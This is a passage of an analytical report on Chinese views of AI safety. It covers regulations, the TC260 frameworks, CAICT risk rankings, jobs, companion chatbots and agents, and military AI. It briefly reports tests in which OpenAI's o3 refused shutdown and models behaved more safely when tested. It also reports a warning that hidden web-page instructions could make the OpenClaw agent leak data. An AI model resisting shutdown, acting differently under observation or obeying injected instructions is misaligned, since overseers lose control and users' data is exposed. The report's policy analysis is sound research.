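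The phrase again uses *anquan*, which here is clearly better translated as "security". Lagging in AI may make a country poorer and militarily weaker, but it doesn't make the country's own machines more likely to escape control. An adviser who uses the phrase in a discussion of AI safety therefore changes the subject from what a machine might do to what a rival state might do. In Sheehan's reading, the phrase keeps the goal of catching up with the United States among the Party's top priorities, even as work on safety grows.

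Some advisers make the same case more carefully. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, told Concordia AI's forum in 2024 that China was a "leading follower", and that its rules therefore had to help the technology develop while setting out reasonable legal responsibilities. An essay published by CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, argues from history that great powers must always stay at the forefront of technology. But it adds that AI differs from earlier technologies because safety and governance are indispensable and will decide who wins.

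Official documents don't consistently put development first either. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. According to Concordia AI, a Party study guide to the Third Plenum said that safety must not be sacrificed for development. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes on a car. Advisers can find an official quotation to support almost any balance between the two, so the quotation they choose is better evidence of their own views than of policy.

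The phrase's appeal may also change with circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment finds that since 2017 Chinese policy has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how advanced leaders thought Chinese AI was and how the economy was doing. The argument based on China being behind should weaken as its models catch up. But DeepSeek's success came when the economy was struggling, which gave leaders a different reason to favour growth.

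Some scholars suspect that talk of extreme risk favours the countries that already lead in AI. Dong (2025), who writes for the same Tsinghua centre, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that when Americans emphasise "existential risks" from "frontier models", they draw attention to Silicon Valley's systems and make its companies look essential to controlling them. Dong says that Europe, China and individual companies also define risk in ways that suit them. This may explain why different groups stress different dangers, but a group that benefits from a warning can still be right about the danger. Dong accepts this and says that technical research and practical safeguards are needed however people define the risks.

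Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticized the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons in a Peking University journal. They wrote that it hides differences in how the technologies work and do harm. They also thought it encouraged people to see AI as a new Cold War between two powers and to forget everyone else. They still want cooperation on AI safety. Some Chinese industry leaders have found the comparison apt. In June 2024, for example, the head of the start-up Baichuan likened AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

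The backwardness argument depends heavily on the doubts about AGI. If extreme risks are remote, a country that slows down gives up wealth and power for little benefit, and the Party phrase is sensible advice. But if AI could escape human control within a decade or two, catching up offers no protection, because an uncontrolled system would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals. A Chinese adviser could still fairly object that it would be pointless for China to slow down alone while American companies carried on, but that is also a reason to seek an agreement.

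People who warn about AI have often avoided choosing between safety and development. In June 2023 the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) said that controlling AI's risks was meant to keep its development steady and healthy, not to hinder it. It said the same of the open letter asking for a pause, although any pause would have delayed development for a time. Zeng, however, explained why safety should come first with superintelligence in an interview with a commentator from the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in February under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry". State newspapers evidently consider this view acceptable to print, even if it isn't policy.

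### AI as a tool for industry and services

In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science, told the China Development Forum that the government had always treated merging AI with the economy as an important goal. That month's Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of plans, introduced an "AI+" initiative to apply AI across fields. It didn't mention AGI, large models or basic AI research, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* (2024). The full AI+ plan followed in August 2025. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that the plan aims for AI to penetrate more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and quotes Xi's instruction to "prioritize practical application".

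Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued in 2023 that creating one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of social resources, because developers would build many applications on a small number of large models. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, thinks there is too much hype about large models, which in his view have some way to go before they are real production tools.

If AI is a component of cars, clinics and toys, AI safety looks like ordinary product safety. Engineers can test the component for its intended use, and regulators can hold the seller responsible when it fails. Zhang Linghan comes close to this position when she separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones. The position also follows fairly naturally from Li and Sun's picture of AI, although they don't draw a conclusion about safety in these remarks. It matches what Graylin and colleagues heard in July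 2026, when Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with the rules and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

The weakness of this approach follows from Li's own argument. If thousands of products depend on a few large models, a fault in one model reaches every product built on it. Testing each product for its intended use may also miss what else the underlying model can do. A shopping assistant might recommend shoes well, while the model behind it could also help someone write malicious software.

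Wide use of AI also brings harms that no product test would catch. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer argues that the better the plan works, the faster these harms will arrive. He points to falling demand for labour and emotional dependence on AI companions. During the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, Chinese technology companies had to switch off AI functions across the country to prevent cheating. Chinese experts are evidently still thinking about catastrophe while the country plans for applications. Singer says that those convened by TC260, the standards committee, have considered whether terrorists could misuse freely downloadable models and whether AI could help novices make biological weapons.

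The promised benefits are uncertain as well. Fu cites Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University who sees little sign of AI's effect in the productivity figures. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. These doubts weaken the case for accepting risks in exchange for growth, though they don't make extreme risks more likely.

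Some people in China see AI as more than a tool. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the columnist Ross Douthat, in *China Doesn’t Worry About A.I. Like We Do*, that it is hard to call the rivalry between the two countries a race because their goals are so different. But *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, describes AGI as the aim of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and institutes, and the national government. Both accounts could be partly right, since Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories treat AGI as one long-term goal among several.

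### Why few people in China sound the alarm

In a survey cited by The New York Times, Chinese respondents were about twice as likely as Americans to say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One explanation its correspondent Vivian Wang reported is that people find AI useful. Most leading Chinese chatbots are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, said that people see the benefits while unemployment and inequality still feel remote.

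Many of the scholars, investors and entrepreneurs Wang spoke to also mentioned China's rapid modernisation. The writer Afra Wang described a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has a smartphone and regularly shops online. Asterisk notes that the economy of the Pearl River Delta, around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes a longer history in which science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. But the evidence that this history shapes present attitudes to AI is mostly stories and educated people's impressions of what other Chinese people feel. Comparing generations, or regions that prospered with regions that lost their factories, would be a better test.

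There is some direct evidence that people trust the state to control AI. Some parents told the newspaper they were comfortable giving their children AI toys or educational tools because the government would not permit anything harmful. The modernisation argument lacks this kind of first-hand explanation, but a few interviews can't show how common such trust is.

The limits on dissent are better documented. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites, and China has no independent trade unions, which are among AI's loudest critics in the West. These limits explain the lack of organised opposition quite well. They explain the optimism in surveys less convincingly, although some respondents may also be cautious in their answers.

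Censorship doesn't seem to keep warnings about superintelligence out of the Chinese media. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland media items about four Western essays on advanced AI, including "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness". The coverage often conveyed the essays' warnings, including that AI might escape human control, urgently and credibly, but avoided subjects such as competition with the United States and Party control. The study looked only at outlets that covered the essays, so it doesn't show how many people have come across them.

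The complaints in the newspaper's report mostly concern more ordinary harms. The founder of a leading video game developer warned that AI-made video would strain intellectual property law. A feminist group found tutorials for making sexual deepfakes openly shared on Chinese social media, and its attempts to report the images failed. More experiences like that could weaken the belief that the government keeps harmful AI from the public.

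## What officials mean by AI safety

China has had national rules on deepfakes since January 2023, so the feminist group's failed complaints suggest weak enforcement more than a gap in the law. Those rules are the second of three regulations with which the CAC began to govern AI. The first, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see in a news feed or an online shop. The third is the generative AI regulation of July 2023.

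Sheehan found that controlling information was a central goal of all three sets of rules, but each has other purposes. The algorithm rules restrict price discrimination and protect workers scheduled by algorithms. The deepfake rules require conspicuous labels on generated content. Developers must also file algorithms with a government registry and assess their security. CAICT's January 2026 governance report, which Ding partly translated, describes filing, assessment and enforcement campaigns as the core of the Chinese system.

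The labelling requirement shows how such rules develop. According to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, officials first included it in the 2021 regulation but hardly enforced it. They then repeated it in a series of more precise regulations and standards, and settled the details only in autumn 2025. A vague sentence in a Chinese policy document can therefore become a binding rule, although many never do.

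### "Controllable" and "under human control"

None of the three regulations is mainly about AI escaping human control. Officials have mostly raised that danger in non-binding documents, often using the word "controllable", which can also mean that China controls the technology. Xi probably meant the latter when he called in 2018 for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI.

The ethical norms of September 2021 use "controllable" in the other sense. The fourth of the six basic principles set out by the science ministry's expert committee is that AI should be controllable and trustworthy. People should be able to refuse an AI service, stop using it whenever they like, and shut down an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. This could apply to a superintelligence, but most of it reads like consumer protection, such as letting bank customers choose a clerk over a chatbot.

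The norms were voluntary, but in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that exception.

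Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated that AI must always remain under human control. CAICT's 2024 risk report opens with the Initiative's call to improve AI's safety/security, reliability, controllability and fairness. The Initiative also proposed a testing system that grades AI by risk. But it is also a diplomatic document that objects to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold others back.

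Xi again called for human control of AI at WAIC on 17 July 2026. The Party-owned newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that his four points were, in order, openness and shared benefits, risk, learning between civilisations, and global governance with an important role for the United Nations. On risk, he said that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Chinese officials often make about American export controls.

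The wording about human control was almost five years old by then. It carries more authority coming from Xi, at the first WAIC he attended, but his reported remarks included no test or threshold that a ministry could apply.

### The clause beside biosecurity and disaster relief

The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight, from July 2024, has a better claim to being a turning point. It appears in a paragraph on public safety, near provisions that Sheehan pointed to, such as those on disaster relief and biosecurity. Those provisions concern hazards that can kill people regardless of their politics, and governments usually manage such hazards through inspections, early warnings and emergency plans.

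The Party also addressed generative AI in a different part of the same decision, alongside internet governance and the management of online opinion. That passage would have been enough if the drafters had only wanted to control what chatbots write, so the separate clause on AI safety is fairly good evidence that they had something besides censorship in mind.

The clause is weaker evidence that officials were thinking about loss of control. The sentence that contains it begins by calling for stronger cybersecurity, so they may have been worried about hacking and data leaks. Crashes of self-driving cars are a public safety problem too. Of the topics mentioned nearby, biosecurity most suggests a concern with loss of control, because regulators in that field try to prevent rare accidents that could spread far beyond the laboratory where they started. But the clause doesn't mention any particular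 danger, and officials had to specify one later.

### Two editions of the safety framework

The first attempt came two months later, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which divides risks into flaws in the technology and harms from its use. It lists the flaws first, including models that nobody can explain, biased training and hallucination. The first of the harms from use concerns false or harmful content, including threats to "ideological security", and the last is that AI might become uncontrollable.

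The drafters listed last the risk that AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. That doesn't prove they cared least about it, since the list runs from cyberspace to the physical world, then to people's thinking and finally to ethics. But their technical measures against ethical risks were to filter data and outputs for discrimination and to equip AI in important sectors with emergency controls, which would do little about a system that had already copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

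"Loss of control" also appears earlier in the same text, where it means an ordinary malfunction after misuse or an attack. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a machine that no longer follows rules or human wishes and people who can no longer manage the machine. An official who mentions loss of control could mean either. TC260 also still treated national control over technology as a safety concern, listing foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the risks.

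Version 2.0, from September 2025, puts much more emphasis on human control. Sheehan and Singer point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with the principle that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new edition had brought existential risks into policy.

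Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab went further in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, he wrote that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". His lab researches this problem, so he had a reason to stress the change. The fact that the CAC published his commentary is better evidence of official interest than his enthusiasm.

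A shutdown switch is a limited safeguard against a system that behaves well until it can resist, the problem Liu and colleagues described in 2021. In its January 2026 report, CAICT itself cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow shutdown. It also cites research on models that behave more safely when they are being tested.

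Open models are an awkward subject for officials because Chinese developers release so many of them. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, change them and run the result without the developer's supervision. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 encouraged open-source release, partly to protect China's supply of AI technology. It warned that flaws in a foundation model could pass into products built on it, but didn't link this risk to openness.

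Version 2.0 makes that connection, and adds that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but find the remedy unsatisfying. TC260 proposes only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. That might help a company that has built on a defective model, but it wouldn't stop criminals from removing the safeguards from a sound one.

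Two law scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models by their capabilities and how widely they could spread. Concordia AI reports that the two didn't consider regulation urgent yet, but thought a jump in capabilities could quickly make it so.

Both editions recommend keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Version 1.0 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make these weapons, and Version 2.0 warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge of them through AI systems that search for documents as they answer. Geopolitechs likens the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The comparison is broadly fair, but one of the details it presents as new, a way to return to an earlier version of a model, was also in the first edition.

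Neither edition is binding, but version 2.0 introduces five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the levels into a formal standard. In April 2026 it listed risk grading among its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI.

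### CAICT's ranking

Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks but doesn't settle which matter most. In a November 2025 report summarised by Concordia AI, CAICT proposed prioritising risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Severe and likely harms that already occur in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they are likely but less severe.

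CAICT rates the risk of AGI becoming self-aware and escaping control as medium to low because the harm, though it would be very severe, is unlikely soon and depends on immature technology. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This method is sensible for deciding what an inspector should check this year, but poor for deciding what researchers should work on. Likelihood and maturity overlap, since CAICT considers loss of control unlikely in large part because the technology is immature, so the method seems to mark that danger down twice for the same reason. It also leaves out how long a remedy would take to develop, which Zeng estimates could be decades.

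Tying the danger to self-awareness probably makes it look more remote than it is. The report's example, AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, is weak evidence of self-awareness because computers exchange data in such forms all the time. The 2021 paper's appeal to consciousness had the same weakness.

CAICT has since paid more attention to the problem. At the end of its January 2026 report, CAICT called it highly uncertain whether an AI more intelligent than people would act in line with humanity's core interests. In February it added deception and loss of control to the subjects of its safety benchmark. The November report didn't discuss the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, although CAICT's president had stressed the issue in public. Three days after that report came out, the State Council called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly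 prominent" in a white paper on arms control.

### Jobs

Concern about jobs has risen more quickly. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks for the coming decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction over those two years.

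He thinks leaders were slow to worry because they had seen China's output per person grow 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while most people whose work disappeared ended up better off. Several influential advisers separately told him that events in Wuhan changed official thinking. In June 2024 a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology firms of snatching drivers' "rice bowls", and about two weeks later one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian, who wasn't seriously hurt.

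That seems a small cause for such a large effect. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no record of it. If the story is true, it would explain much of the effect, because the Party takes collective protest over economic grievances very seriously.

The official response to AI's effects on jobs began with the AI+ plan of August 2025, which promotes the adoption of AI but also calls for "employment risk assessments" of AI applications. Within months, a national standard included guidance on how to carry out these assessments, though companies aren't required to do them. Version 2.0 of the safety framework predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", whereas version 1.0 had mentioned only changing views of employment. The labour ministry promised new policies in January 2026, and the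 five-year plan published in March called for action on AI's effects on employment.

Beijing's labour authorities have publicised one firmer measure, an arbitrator's ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI could now do the job. The law allows dismissal when circumstances change in ways neither side could foresee or control, but adopting AI is the company's choice. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow layoffs and gain time. Large welfare payments seem less likely, since Xi has warned against a "welfarism" that makes people idle.

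Officials worry about the public's fear as well as unemployment itself. In March 2026 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran the headline "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable." The headline applies "controllable," a word from Xi's 2018 speech, to people's feelings as well as to AI.

### Companion chatbots and agents

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, so tutoring programs and office assistants are exempt. AI Safety in China found the final rules easier for companies to follow than the December 2025 draft. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed to be considering suicide, whereas the final text calls for "necessary intervention measures", such as offering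 help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

The agencies made the rules stricter for children. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. Foreign cases had already drawn attention to the danger. CAICT cited a lawsuit in which an American couple blamed ChatGPT for the suicide of their 16-year-old son.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often with access to a user's files and accounts. They became a public issue in China in early 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions were insecure. In mid-March CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and that it could misunderstand what its user wanted.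 A week later the Ministry of State Security published guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after a popular nickname for using OpenClaw. Concordia AI reports that the manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

TC260 followed with a draft guide to using OpenClaw safely and a 90-page report on agents in general. The report identifies 11 threats, mostly practical, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, and proposes eight new standards. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Engineers in China may first encounter concern about loss of control in this form, as permissions and stop commands for a program that reads someone's email. These measures are useful against present agents, which mostly go wrong through error or attack, but an agent that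 hid its intentions would be harder to control.

### The unfinished AI law

China still regulates AI through separate rules for different problems. In 2023 the State Council announced plans for a comprehensive AI law, but the national legislature's later plans were vaguer, and such a law no longer seems urgent. Legal scholars have kept writing drafts. By April 2026 three groups had done so, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University.

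Extreme risks have become more prominent in this work. The Academy's scholars want developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophes that loss of control might cause. Zhou Hui, who leads one of the drafting groups, has proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or use of particular high-risk systems. He wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power. The 13-page Nanjing draft leaves most details to later regulations.

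Zhou accepts that the scholars disagree on whether China needs such a law. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against one, saying that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. *AI Safety in China* nevertheless described strong momentum for a law among legal scholars that spring. Their drafts are poor evidence of what the government plans, though they show what well-connected experts would like it to do.

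### Whether official views are converging with foreign ones

Some Western researchers and developers see Chinese views moving towards their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Sheehan argues more narrowly that Chinese officials' idea of AI safety has begun to include concerns raised abroad. Some Chinese experts encourage this view, and one told China Daily that Framework 2.0 further aligned China with international norms.

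Colville of the China Media Project objects that political control is part of what Chinese officials mean by safety. His best evidence is the CAC's testing standard, because developers must meet it before launching a model in China. He also found sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. They test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

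Sheehan and Singer accept much of this. They call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and don't expect that to change. CAICT's November 2025 report is consistent with this. It found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods, but that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

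So the two sides disagree more about which documents matter most than about the facts. The lists of dangers have converged, but the priorities have converged much less and the binding requirements hardly at all. The circuit breakers and the ban on weapons data in Framework 2.0 are not disguised censorship, since neither is needed to keep a chatbot from discussing Taiwan.

The Party also has its own reason to fear loss of control because, as Sheehan and Singer note, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Officials' commitment to censorship is therefore no evidence that they are pretending to fear this danger.

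This doesn't answer Colville's deeper objection. He cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who lists authoritarian governments' use of AI to manipulate information as a catastrophic risk. An AI that always obeyed the Party would be perfectly "controllable", but for Colville that obedience could be the danger. The disagreement is about who should control AI, so better engineering can't settle it.

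Views converge most clearly among the experts whom the state brings together. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report that warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous models. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. But Concordia AI noted that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety. Chinese regulators can already keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers, but the power to halt a system that threatens human survival is still only a proposal by the scholar Zhou Hui.

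## Chinese views on the risks of military AI

Chinese officials were worried about AI in war years before TC260 included circuit breakers in its civilian safety framework. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met foreign ministry officials, leaders of military research organisations, think-tank experts and company executives. He described the conversations in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

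One Chinese official said that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks machines instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack. Others feared that AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely, because countries had not agreed on norms for using it. For example, a commander who sees an unmanned aircraft cross a border can't easily tell whether someone ordered it there or its software went wrong. A scholar at a think tank of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, privately supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. He thought such controls would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

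Allen heard much more enthusiasm in public. At a Beijing defence forum in October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong said that China would use "intelligent technology" to narrow the gap with the leading military powers. The next day Zeng Yi, an executive at a large defence company (not the scientist of the same name who warns of extinction), predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. The Chinese manufacturer Ziyan was already advertising an armed drone that it said could carry out precision strikes autonomously.

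Gregory Allen concluded that most Chinese leaders thought military use of AI was inevitable and pursued it aggressively, even though they worried about an arms race. He thought the worry could still be sincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. His account is good evidence that people inside the system had these worries. But officials have a reason to sound cooperative with a visiting American, and private conversations can't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

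### Fu Ying on accidents and escalation

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS at Tsinghua, has made the fullest public case that military AI is dangerous. In July 2018 she told a large conference that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind. She and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed the Brookings Institution, explained the military side of that threat in a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The essays followed three unofficial day-long meetings between Chinese and American experts.

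Fu Ying described three dangers. Technical defects could make it hard for an attacker to limit a strike, and heavy damage to civilians could then widen the conflict. Another country could contaminate the data used to train a reconnaissance system, which could mislead commanders into sending forces to meet a threat that didn't exist. The third danger lay in cooperation between people and machines, which she called the "ultimate challenge". Machines lack common sense, intuition and any sense of responsibility, and people can't easily interpret them, so a machine's mistake in battle could grow into an international crisis.

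Speed makes all of these risks worse, and John Allen reported that both Chinese and American experts worried about it. If two automated systems respond to each other within seconds, their commanders may not have time to find out that the first move was an error.

Fu Ying thought countries were unlikely to agree on a total ban on AI weapons, and she didn't ask for one. She considered militarisation "all but inevitable". The Chinese experts proposed sorting weapons into five grades, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what role people keep at each grade. Fu also wanted countries to prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She presumably meant something narrower than the literal wording, which would rule out every decision aid, since by her own account no AI has a sense of responsibility.

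In a later essay, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu Ying wrote that the Chinese and American scholars were working on norms against using AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. She also complained that the American government showed little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. She sees the rivalry itself as part of the danger. In February 2025, according to China-US Focus, she recalled telling Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt that people would find a way to keep AI under control as long as the two countries cooperated.

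### The debate in Chinese military journals

Fu Ying writes partly for foreign readers. PLA officers and defence engineers also write about AI for one another, and two CSET studies have examined their articles.

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020. Their authors expected AI to undermine strategic stability, roughly the condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first. They most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation, or weaken a country's ability to retaliate. A country deters a nuclear attack partly by keeping missiles that would survive one. If an American system could track China's mobile launchers, Chinese leaders would be less sure that their missiles would survive, and in a crisis they might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

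These authors were especially worried about American AI systems, including an anti-ship missile, automated hacking tools and software that helps commanders make decisions. They tended to overestimate these systems, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. CSET compares their fears to the "missile gap" that Americans imagined during the Cold War. They also often cited the gap with the United States as a reason for China to speed up its own work, which helped drive the arms race they feared.

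Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the scholars he cites thought new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. He adds in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* that many feared the escalation could be rapid and even nuclear.

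Much of Chinese authors' concern about military AI was about reliability. They wrote that AI systems couldn't explain their recommendations or tell combatants from civilians, and that an enemy could fool them with doctored images or data. Some warned that people might lose control of the systems, which could lead to escalation. One objection concerned nuclear command and early warning, where an unexplained alarm would be most dangerous. Others pointed out that China has little combat data for training its weapons because it hasn't fought a war for more than four decades. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper.

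These articles are better evidence of belief than a diplomatic speech, because they were written for Chinese specialists, who would notice a false description. But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show what share of military writers is worried. He doesn't claim that the authors influence the PLA, and he notes that censorship may have shaped what they published.

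An engineer who complains that a targeting system is unreliable may simply want a better one, and the authors who raised such worries generally favoured building these weapons despite the risks. Metcalf (2022) found only a handful of PLA sources with much authority on the ethics of military AI. A newer survey by RAND (2026) draws on more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025. It links the PLA's adoption of AI to its goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

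### Which weapons the 2018 definition would ban

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries supporting a ban, a list that grew to 26 during the meeting. The delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of such weapons, so countries could still develop and build them. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that on the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

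A few days earlier, the delegation had published a paper that gave these weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, they act without human control for the whole task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings, expanding their abilities beyond what people expected.

Suppose an army releases a drone with a machine gun over a city. After launch, nobody directs it or can call it back. It shoots at anyone it finds, soldier or civilian, and learns from each attack until it attacks in ways its makers didn't foresee. This drone has all five characteristics, so China's proposal would ban its use.

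Suppose a second drone carries the same gun and also chooses its targets and fires without human approval. It shoots only at people it identifies as enemy soldiers, its software doesn't change, and an operator can call it off. The proposal would allow this drone, even though it fits the Chinese military's own definition of an AI weapon. The PLA's 2011 dictionary, quoted by Kania, defines one as a weapon that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets.

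Gregory Allen called China's 2018 definition of lethal autonomous weapons "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban based on it would be useless, because armies have hardly any use for a drone that meets the definition and might turn on its own side. They have plenty of uses for drones that fall outside it. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the same characteristics and proposes a treaty against "unacceptable" weapons, which have "all of the five characteristics". "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate its acceptable weapons.

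These two categories leave a gap. If the first drone only gained a working recall button, it would no longer have all five characteristics, but it wouldn't be acceptable either, because it would still shoot at children. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, but China's proposed treaty would place no further limits on this drone. The drafters also modeled the treaty on the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which forbids countries to use or transfer the lasers but not to develop them.

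### From the 2021 position paper to the 2025 white paper

China addressed military AI more broadly in a position paper submitted to the same weapons convention in December 2021. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and said it covered research and deployment as well as use, according to Xinhua (2021). China used the paper to ask countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and to warn of miscalculation and escalation, the same risks that officials had described to Gregory Allen three years earlier. But the paper contained no binding limits, and a government can easily support a general call for prudence.

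The commitment on nuclear weapons is more specific. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself. It doesn't clearly rule out AI in early-warning systems, so a leader could still order a launch because software had raised a false alarm. The two leaders also didn't agree on a way to check compliance. Xi probably gave up little by making the promise, since, as Kania had observed in 2018, China's military values centralised control and is reluctant to give even its human officers much freedom.

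The State Council's arms control white paper of November 2025 extended the principle of human control to weapon systems in general. Concordia AI reports that the white paper also called for quality controls and ways to respond to risks, and repeated China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race. In its passage on missile defence, the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused "a certain country", meaning the United States, of pursuing the Golden Dome system "without restraint". It described China's own missiles as purely defensive.

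### Real concern or pressure on the United States

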